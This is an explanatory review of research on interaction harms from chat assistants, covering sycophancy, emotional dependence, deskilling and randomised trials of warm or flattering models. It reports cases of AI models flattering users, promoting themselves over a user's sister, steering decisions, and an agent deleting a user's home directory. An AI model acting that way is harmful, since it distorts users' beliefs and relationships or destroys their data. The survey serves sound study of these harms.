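# Interaction harms from generative AI, and whether research can keep pace with how people use it

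## What is an interaction harm?

Interaction harms are injuries to a person's beliefs, judgement, feelings, skills or relationships that build up over repeated exchanges with an AI system. Researchers use the term mostly for chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the best-known products of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request). Someone may have suffered such a harm if they stop thinking hard decisions through after a year of asking a chatbot what to do, or if they see less of their friends because the chatbot is easier company. Each reply they received may have been fine on its own, so a developer who tests one reply at a time can miss the harm.

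### Chat assistants, and how people test them

A user of a chat assistant writes or speaks a message and gets a reply, and that pair is one turn. A session is a series of turns in one sitting. A language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text, produces each reply from the session so far. The tenth reply therefore depends on the previous nine turns as well as the latest message.

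How much AI assistants remember between sessions has changed quickly. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, described typical sessions as starting afresh, with little memory of the user. By October 2026, *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethics paper on chatbots with human-like manners, treated memory of earlier exchanges as an ordinary design feature that leads users to experience the product as a relationship. Memory matters here because it makes many short conversations more like one long one. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) raises the possibility that memory also strengthens the feedback between what a user brings to the assistant and what comes back.

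An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model does, or of how using it affects people. Most evaluations of AI safety are static, meaning the researcher writes a fixed set of prompts and scores each reply in isolation. For example, a researcher might send a model a thousand requests for racist jokes and count the refusals. The method is cheap and repeatable, and it works well for content that is obviously harmful on its own. In an interactive evaluation, the researcher follows an exchange over many turns and observes how the model's behaviour changes and what happens to the user.

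The distinction between static and interactive evaluations has changed. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) called an evaluation interactive if people took part in it as subjects. The rewritten paper, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025), classifies evaluations by what the researcher captures. A study in which five hundred volunteers each read a single reply now counts as static. An automated test with a simulated user (a language model instructed to play a person) can count as interactive, provided that it follows the exchange as it develops and that someone has checked the results against effects on real people. The newer definition is better because a study of first replies can't show what happens at turn forty, however many volunteers take part.

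### Where the definition comes from

Lujain Ibrahim of the Oxford Internet Institute led both papers. In the 2025 version, Ibrahim and colleagues define interaction harms as problems that "develop over time through repeated interaction, rather than through isolated outputs". Their usual examples are unsuitable attachments to a chatbot, social manipulation, and people relying on the system to think for them. The 2024 version had only the phrase "interaction-specific harms" and was mostly about method. The 2025 version focuses on the harms themselves and takes its moral terms from a proposal called interactional ethics.

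Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) made that proposal in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* Developers at the time judged a model's replies mainly by whether they were helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts and colleagues thought this left out how people treat one another in conversation, where the same words can be kind or insulting depending on who hears them and when. They wanted to judge a chatbot as one would a colleague, by whether it treats people with respect. They divided respect into three duties: to affirm the user's sense of autonomy, of competence and of self-worth.

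They also sorted the ways a conversation can cause harm. Some exchanges harm the user directly, sometimes covertly, as when a fitness assistant says "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" Others push the user into doing something harmful, through false information or pressure ("Why are you ignoring me?"). In the last group, the harm builds up over many exchanges. A user may tolerate an assistant that once repeats a mistake they carefully corrected, or forgets something they thought important, but find it demeaning by the twentieth time.

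Ibrahim and colleagues' concept grows out of this last group but makes one large change by including harm to users who feel very well treated. Alberts and colleagues were concerned mainly with how the user feels treated, and users generally know when an assistant keeps slighting them.

### The student and the companion

Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply passes a standard safety test, but the way the student makes decisions gradually changes, and the student becomes emotionally dependent on the companion.

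If the student sends the companion, say, twenty messages a day for four months, they receive about 2,400 replies. A tester who scores each reply for abuse, dangerous instructions and false claims would pass them all. The companion might agree that the flatmate was unfair, then two days later sympathise about a skipped seminar and suggest a quiet evening in. A kind friend might say either. But by the end of the four months, the student has started talking to the companion first about the quarrel with the flatmate, the choice of courses and the bad nights, and perhaps talks to nobody else about them.

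To find that, a researcher has to measure whom the student consults, how they decide, and how they feel when the service is down. The researcher needs these measurements from before and after the student starts using the companion, because the student may have been lonely to begin with, and preferably also from a group of similar students who never used one.

The student example is a thought experiment. It shows that an AI system with a spotless test record can still harm a user, but not how often this happens. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* similarly limits its comparison between chatbots and social media, using it to identify mechanisms to investigate without assuming that repeated use is harmful.

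### Harms that add up, and behaviour that turns up late

The harm in the student's case is compositional, meaning that parts which are harmless individually add up to something harmful. The same can happen in hiring. A recruiter who reads one slightly slanted summary of a candidate will probably not make a serious mistake. But the same slant across hundreds of summaries can change who gets an interview, even though no single summary would seem biased to a reviewer.

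A harm is emergent when the model's own behaviour changes during a conversation, so that it gives a reply at turn eight that it would not have given at turn one. Ibrahim and colleagues point to models that profess human-like desires only after a few turns. A more recent case comes from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for testing how models affect their users. An exhausted user asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, whether it understood them better than their sister did. At first the model distinguished AI replies from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it said it offered "100% focus" and called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It also disclosed that it had no human empathy, but this did little to offset its self-promotion.

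Emergent behaviour and compositional harm call for different tests. A tester can catch emergent behaviour by letting the conversation run and scoring the late replies too, because the bad reply, such as the sentence about the flawed human conversation, appears in the transcript. Longer transcripts help much less with compositional harm, because every line may be fine. The only decisive evidence of that harm is a change in the person. The two can also occur together. One disparaging comparison with a user's sister is a bad reply, and a month of them might lead the user to call her less often.

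### Who gets hurt, and in what kind of use

Ibrahim and colleagues sort harmful scenarios by what the user is trying to do and who suffers for it.

- **Misuse.** The user means to do harm, for instance by working through the plan of a cyberattack with the model's help.
- **Unintended harm to the user.** The student wanted company and ended up dependent.
- **Unintended harm to others.** The recruiter wanted to save time, and the cost falls on applicants who never touched the system.

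Misuse fits the term "interaction harm" least well. The exchange may run to many turns, but the victim is outside it and the user gets what they wanted. Harm to others is too easily overlooked. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the friend or partner the user is quarrelling with, who is harmed when a chatbot keeps telling the user they are right. That person cannot contest the advice and may not know it exists.

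The kind of use matters as well. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish five modes of interaction by how person and model divide the work.

| Mode | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | Both work on the same thing together | Person and model write and revise a report in alternation |
| Directive | The person hands over a task entirely | "Produce a marketing campaign" |
| Assistive | The person leads and the model supports | The model suggests edits while the person writes |
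| Cooperative | Each makes a separate part of a shared product | The model draws the charts and the person writes the analysis |
| Explorative | There is no set task | Casual conversation or brainstorming |

A user can slide from one mode into another without deciding to. In another of its case studies, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes decision support turning into decision substitution. The model helped a user deliberate, briefly advocated a choice on the user's behalf, then went back to helping them deliberate. The user had asked for something assistive and, in that moment, got something closer to directive. A single instance is trivial, but if this became a habit, a person might stop making their own decisions while believing that they only ask for input.

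### If the user likes it

The student may be delighted with the companion. Is it still a harm?

Ifländer and colleagues count damage to someone's emotional life as harm "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual", because long interaction with AI may change the feelings that would let a person notice the loss. They compare this to what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to fit their circumstances. A woman who has gradually stopped caring about her old friends will not miss them, so she will report that nothing is wrong.

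The argument is coherent but a little alarming as a method. If a user's contentment cannot count as evidence against a diagnosis of harm, something else must, or researchers will decide every case by their own idea of a good life. Ifländer and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They want evidence beyond what users report at the time, and they concede that the measures for it do not yet exist.

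Kirk and colleagues describe a conflict within the user, between a present self who wants comfort tonight and a future self who may wish that somebody had pushed back. They admit that nobody has a practical way to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence, but they suggest asking whether users would endorse the pattern on reflection if someone made them aware of it. A widower who knows what his companion app is, and still prefers an evening with it to an evening alone, would pass that test. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the literature on human-like chatbots, reaches a similar position. It found that acceptability depended on disclosure, context, and whether users knowingly enter into a kind of make-believe, and it found no case for or against human-like design in itself.

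*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how far to trust a user's approval. It examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that the exchange could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe signs. Most users who adopted a false belief with the assistant's encouragement and apparently acted on it kept believing it and voiced no regret. Other users, who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives, regretted it and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

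So approval in the moment is evidence that an interaction did no harm, but only weak evidence. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer, and if people want on reflection to hand over some decisions, it is hard to call that a harm.

### Deference, new habits and lost skills

The same paper gives the most careful account of the concept's limits. Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could leave the person with the false belief that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic need above conservation.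 Or the person could understand the facts and their own values but submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates their position.

Under this definition, neither changed behaviour nor deference is a harm in itself. Most technology exists to change behaviour, children sensibly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. Deference becomes harmful when it leaves a person with false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions they would disown. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, reaches a compatible position from the theory of knowledge. It warns against blind deference and proposes that people weigh an AI's output as part of their total evidence, which keeps them engaged with the question and slows the loss of their own expertise.

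Sharma and colleagues also distinguish the potential for disempowerment from actual disempowerment. In their doctor and patient example, the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the relationship has the potential to disempower the patient. Whether it does depends on how the doctor uses that position. The paper mostly measures disempowerment potential, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly values. It found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

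Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) define a harm as a bad outcome that has already occurred and can be observed, and a risk as the likelihood and size of one that might occur. A count of risky conversations therefore doesn't measure how many people were harmed. It can overstate or understate that number, since a user may ignore bad advice, or may follow it and never come back to report what happened.

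Researchers disagree most about whether losing a skill counts as a harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. In their view, a loss disempowers only if the skill was integral to perceiving the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) is stricter. It argues that assistants optimised for immediate helpfulness may undermine people's long-term capabilities, and that this is already a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve human ends. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that skills are lost gradually and partially, so nobody should wait until one has vanished to take notice. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that the danger lies in unstructured delegation,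 because human thinking has always become more abstract as it developed.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify which skill is lost. Celestial navigation doesn't affect how most people run their lives, but telling a sound argument from a slick one does, and so does sticking with a problem after the first failure. Sharma and colleagues' exception covers both of these skills. The remaining disagreement is about when the harm occurs. Someone may no longer be able to check an argument but have an assistant that has always been right so far. Their beliefs are accurate and their actions suit them, so under the outcome-based definition they haven't been harmed yet. Still, it would be odd to tell them that they have lost nothing. Losing a skill like this should count as an interaction harm in its own right, though losing celestial navigation should not.

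Using AI also does not always make people lose skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which, unlike in several earlier studies, learners with an AI assistant did not score significantly worse on a later unaided test than learners without one. The assistant gave complete solutions only to learners who explicitly asked for them, and fewer than 40% of those who had the assistant and no other intervention ever did. A small obstacle like having to ask may largely determine whether an assistant helps people do the work or does it for them.

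### The wider sense

Some researchers use a nearly identical term much more broadly. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collect "human-AI interaction harms" from Reddit posts, including privacy leaks, fraud, and AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) that run out of control. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. The researchers too separate risk from harm, but they count fear and anxiety about AI as setbacks even when nothing else has happened.

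The broad usage dates back to at least 2021. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) has a category, "Human-Computer Interaction Harms", that covers overreliance as well as the extraction of private information and the stereotypes that a "female assistant" perpetuates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of specialists, has a human-computer interaction category that includes emotional dependence, weakened social ties, the misuse of trust to harvest personal data, and reliance on AI in a medical emergency.

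The deleted directory is a serious harm, but one log entry is enough to establish it, without following the user for months. Whether a harm can be established that way is a fair rule of thumb for telling the narrow sense from the wide one, though some cases fall on the border. Rowe and colleagues describe a person who had used a chatbot as a therapist, deleted everything, and was still "terrified" that the chats would leak. A leak would be a single event, but the person had confided the material over a series of conversations. They also record grief at the withdrawal of an AI companion, which is similar because the company switches the product off in a day, but the loss hurts because of the attachment the user had already formed.

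## How does repeated use affect people, and what have controlled trials found?

In a long exchange with a chatbot, the user's message shapes the reply, the reply changes what the user thinks or feels, and that change shapes the next message. A small effect can grow through this loop, or it can fade because something else in the user's life counteracts it.

### How a belief can drift

Take a man who thinks there is a 10% chance that his business partner is stealing from him. She isn't. He keeps raising it with an assistant that tends to agree with him. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and suppose that each affirming reply multiplies his odds by 1.1. (This is an invented illustration, and nobody should read 1.1 as a measurement.) His belief then grows like this:

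| Affirming replies so far | His belief that she is stealing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 40 | 83% |
| 46 | 90% |

The first reply moves him by less than one percentage point. The largest step, near the middle, is about 2.4 points, which few questionnaires would detect. But at twenty affirming replies a day, he would reach 90% on the third day.

He gets there because he treats each reply as fresh evidence, although the assistant knows nothing about his partner except what he has told it. This also requires that he hear no other opinion. If his sister divided his odds by 1.1 as often as the assistant multiplied them, he would stay at about 10%. The number of replies he needs also depends heavily on the multiplier, and at 1.05 it would be about 90.

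A model that agrees with everyone pushes each user further in the direction they already lean. A researcher who averaged suspicious users with trusting ones might therefore find no change, even though everyone had become more extreme. An ordinary bias is easier to detect in an average because it pushes everyone the same way. For example, a model that slightly favours one kind of job candidate pushes every recruiter towards that kind.

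### Why careful reasoning may not be enough

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a careful thinker would see through a chatbot's sycophancy. They built a mathematical model of a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and simulated 100 rounds of conversation with a chatbot that was also a mathematical model. Each conversation was about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous.

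She starts undecided, giving each of two opinions a 50% chance of being right. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making it up if necessary. She then updates her belief, and the next round starts. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

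She takes every report as honest, so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5, up or down. Once reports for the false answer outnumber those for the true one by twelve, she is more than 99% certain of something false, which the researchers call a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. Spirals were significantly more common when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and they happened half the time when all of them were. In the other half, she became just as sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. A chatbot that made things up at random, without regard to her opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer, so agreeing with her does harm beyond that of the falsehoods alone.

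Restricting the chatbot to genuine evidence made spirals rarer, but they still increased with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose what to report. When the user voices the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. On these figures, once the user is more than about 71% convinced of the false answer, a chatbot that always flatters but never lies will tend to strengthen that belief.

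Warning the user also helped. The researchers gave her full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works and let her estimate from its replies how sycophantic this one was. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was obvious enough for her to detect. A sycophantic chatbot that told the truth was harder for her to detect than one that lied, and so more dangerous to her. Chandra and colleagues point to two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

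These results show that a spiral is possible without stupidity or wishful thinking. They don't measure how often spirals happen, because the researchers chose numbers that seemed plausible and made the chatbot the user's only source of evidence for all 100 rounds. The researchers describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist. That is right about reasoning, but people have other protections. For example, someone who reasons badly but talks every day with a sceptical colleague may well be safer than a perfect Bayesian who talks only to a chatbot.

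### Comfort and convenience

People can become attached to a chatbot without believing anything false about it. Someone who writes to one on a bad evening gets a warm answer within seconds, without waking anybody or owing a favour. The relief makes them more likely to turn to the chatbot first next time. Their friends then hear less from them and know less about their lives, and ringing those friends feels harder.

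In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) use the distinction between liking and wanting from addiction research to describe how repeated AI use could harm people. People normally want what they like, but they can also keep seeking out an experience that pleases them less and less. In severe cases, such as gambling, this ruins lives. In milder and far more common cases, such as heavy smartphone use, it mostly takes time away from sleep, exercise and other people.

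People who delegate work to an assistant miss the practice of doing it themselves. A student who asks for the answer at the first difficulty gets less practice at the difficult part and gets used to leaving it to someone else when they are stuck. Later, they are worse at checking the assistant's answers, so they are more tempted to let it do the checking too.

### Tracing a harm from the model to the person

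To show that any of this happens, a researcher has to connect something about the model to something about the user. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend writing out the suspected chain in advance, as a causal trace. For flattery, the trace might begin with the developer training the model on users' ratings of single replies. This training leads the model to affirm people more than it should, and a user comes away surer that he is right and doesn't apologise to his brother. The researcher then knows to vary how much the model affirms the user, and to measure how certain he is and whether he apologises. Counting flattering sentences would measure only the model's behaviour, not its effect on the user.

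Ibrahim and colleagues group the things worth measuring under three headings:

- **Psychological state.** Questionnaires capture beliefs, attitudes and feelings. The Decision Regret Scale, for example, asks people how they feel about a choice they made.
- **Behaviour.** During the session, a researcher can count queries and revisions or time the gaps between them. Afterwards, they can check whether the user followed the advice.
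- **The joint product.** This is the quality of whatever person and model made together, such as the accuracy of a summary.

Judging only the work a person produces with AI can be misleading, because that work may improve while the person gets worse at doing it alone. A student may hand in their best essay yet with an assistant's help and be unable to write the next one without it.

Testing the rest of the chain requires an experiment. In a randomised trial, people are assigned to different versions of the model by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a large enough difference at the end can be attributed to the model. Researchers often report this difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread between people. A *d* of 0.2 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher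 average would score higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

### When the assistant goes away

The simplest test of delegation is to take the assistant away and see what people can do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* did this with reading comprehension. In the experiment, 85 people had an AI assistant for a set of problems and 83 worked alone, then everyone did three final problems unaided. Those who had lost the assistant solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone, and they skipped more of them. Earlier experiments in the same paper showed the same pattern with mathematics.

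On a three-problem test, the gap is about 0.4 of a problem. It is still good evidence of its kind because it is based on people's behavior rather than self-reports. The skipping is the more interesting result because it suggests that some participants could have solved a problem but chose not to try.

But the test came straight after the assisted problems, so some people may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing the tool halfway through. It also didn't measure whether the same people would have done worse a week later, or after a year of assisted homework. The kind of help probably matters too, judging by the deskilling experiment described earlier, in which learners had to ask for full solutions.

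### Flattering advice

The best-known trials of sycophancy concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, for which they registered their analysis plans in advance. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version that took their side or one that took the other side.

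People who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more, rated its replies higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a stranger's dispute and read one reply. The effects were larger, with willingness to make amends falling by 28% and 21%. People presumably hold firmer views about their own quarrels, so studies of imagined ones may exaggerate the effect. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read a flattering one. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written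 the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Like the result for the warned user in the Bayesian model, this suggests that scepticism about the source offers limited protection.

The trial's main weakness is that it compares praise with condemnation. According to the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the flattering version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version was instructed to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap must therefore come from people who felt chastened, but the data don't show how much. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that they had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them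 as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral comparison and studied people over time. Their longest study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had twelve conversations of seven to twenty turns. The researchers chose topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where the user was considering something unwise and uncritical support could do real damage. To make the neutral version, they had the model write a reply, then used a second call to the model to remove anything validating.

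The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.20). People generally preferred to ask friends and family for personal advice rather than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group (*d* = 0.19).

A companion experiment suggests how this happens. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected making a friend or relative understand them to take more effort (*d* = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (*d* = 0.26).

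Many of the feared effects didn't appear. People who used the sycophantic AI spent as much time with other people as those who used the neutral one, and felt about as well understood by them. They didn't become less intellectually humble or rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. The version of the AI made no difference to their emotional wellbeing. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other party more, or consider the other side less, than a neutral conversation did. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but it does strengthen the suspicion that part of the effect they found came from the scolding.

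The result about social satisfaction is also hard to interpret. The researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory, and it relies on self-report. A lower score could mean that people's time with friends got worse, or that they came to expect more from it. Ibrahim and colleagues favour a change in perception because the amount of time people spent with others didn't change. Either would be a loss, but becoming less satisfied with the same friendships is a different problem from having those friendships deteriorate.

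The trial offers mixed evidence that harm accumulates. The shift towards AI advice appeared early and persisted, whereas a harm that builds up should have started near zero and grown. Participants' feeling that the AI understood them did grow from session to session, and it grew faster in the sycophantic group, even though the researchers wiped the chat history each time so the model had no record of earlier sessions.

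Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. They looked for susceptible groups, such as people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, and didn't find the effects concentrated there. That makes a slight change in many people more plausible than a severe change in a few. But the argument from scale depends on the change lasting, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it deepens, levels off or disappears when people stop. About one in six participants with an AI didn't complete all twelve sessions.

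In a final experiment, 500 participants chatted briefly with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set out to test how people are affected by a model that befriends them, rather than one that agrees with them. They needed to set the model's friendliness precisely, so they took Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the pattern made the model chatty, humorous and inclined to talk about its feelings, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. In tests, users could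 easily override a written instruction by asking the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, but the steering kept working.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity, to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomized how warm the model was (on five levels), whether each person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions a month later.

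The following differences are between people with a warm model and people with a cold one, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The AI is more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
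| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold models more. Sadness at parting increased in every group, and faster with warm models. The researchers had predicted that liking and wanting would separate in this way. The result also matters for how developers train models, because people who rate a reply after one exchange do so when friendliness appeals to them most.

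Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting, and participants found the warmest model off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. Newer models tended to be warmer than older ones, and the typical 2025 model was slightly less warm than the setting at which attachment peaked.

After a month, the warm models had no detectable effect on participants' mental health or social lives. The differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out anything large. People felt slightly better right after each chat with a warm model, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Those who talked about their personal problems ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who talked about policy (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved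 and the personal group had not changed, so the gap may reflect a missed improvement more than harm from confiding in the AI. This comparison is weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to one session or twenty.

Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but memory barely affected how much they liked it and had no detectable effect on most other outcomes. Even without memory, a warm model gave people the impression that it knew them. A month may be too short for memory to matter, or people may confide in any model that sounds interested in them.

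The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers labelled a sign of dependency. They calculated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when warm models were combined with personal conversations.

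"Wanting" was measured by agreement with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, and most of the average rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. Ratings also fluctuate, so some participants would have landed in the dependency group by chance. The difference between warm and cold models, about four percentage points, is more reliable than the 23% figure. It indicates a trend among ordinary people and isn't enough for a clinical diagnosis.

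Kirk and colleagues included one test that measured behaviour rather than self-reported feelings. After the last session, participants could leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the AI. 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But when the researchers averaged over the settings, warm and cold models did not differ significantly, partly because unexpectedly many people said goodbye to the coldest one. Some of them felt worse for it. The effect of warmth on attachment was therefore clear in the questionnaires but less clear in this behaviour.

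Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. On standard tests, its sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest, though they used a narrower range in the trial. Some of the apparent effects of friendliness may therefore come from the model agreeing with people more.

### Does talking to a chatbot help lonely people?

Companion chatbots may reduce loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed companion users and a control group for a week and concluded that the companions reduced loneliness. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots handle lonely and attached users, cites two more recent studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites several studies that link companion use to greater loneliness and, in a subgroup of users, to deepening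 dependence.

Part of the conflict comes from what researchers compare chatbots with. A week with a friendly chatbot may well be better than a week with nothing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a tougher test that randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, though the trial was only large enough to reliably detect effects of around *d* = 0.4 or more, twice the size of those in the three-week study of sycophancy.

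The largest trial of ChatGPT also found little. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

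Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better than not using one. OpenAI reported in its summary of the study that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially in heavy users. The revised paper, which is the better source, doesn't support that claim.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. Because participants decided how long they talked to the chatbot, and the researchers controlled only which kind they used, this finding doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful. A woman whose marriage breaks up in the second week might talk to the chatbot for hours and be lonelier at the end of the month, even if the chatbot had no effect on her loneliness or reduced it. OpenAI concedes that the link between extended daily use and worse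 outcomes is a correlation.

The same caution applies to favorable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, participants who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness, the opposite of the pattern in the ChatGPT trial. Chatting more may have helped them, or those who felt better for it may have kept chatting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use a chatbot, which is hard to enforce for a month and nearly impossible for a year.

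To study longer periods, therefore, researchers mostly have to observe what people already do. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and then surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently through reduced contact with other people. A year is a far more realistic span than three or four weeks, and the loss of human contact is what one would expect from the attachment mechanism. But the study did not assign people to use the service, and only 439 of them answered the second survey. The analysis includes a statistical correction for people dropping out, which depends on assumptions about why they did. The 743 who didn't reply may have been doing badly, or they may have lost interest in Character.AI and started spending more time with other people.

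## Why do tests of single replies miss these harms?

Few AI safety tests follow people for weeks. Most are static, and Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in static tests. These tests can't show what happens later in a conversation. They assume that all users are the same, which *Safe for Whom?* (2025) also criticizes. They also measure the model rather than its effect on people, so they lack construct validity for interaction harms, meaning they don't measure what they claim to measure.

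### How few tests involve people

Criticism of single-reply tests dates from about the time ChatGPT was released. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people use four language models for five tasks, including crosswords, summaries and casual conversation. They collected 1,015 records of the exchanges, which included every query and edit as well as the final result, and asked users about enjoyment as well as quality. Models that scored better on ordinary tests were not always better to work with, and in some cases the lowest-scoring model did as well as the others, or better, when a person was using it.

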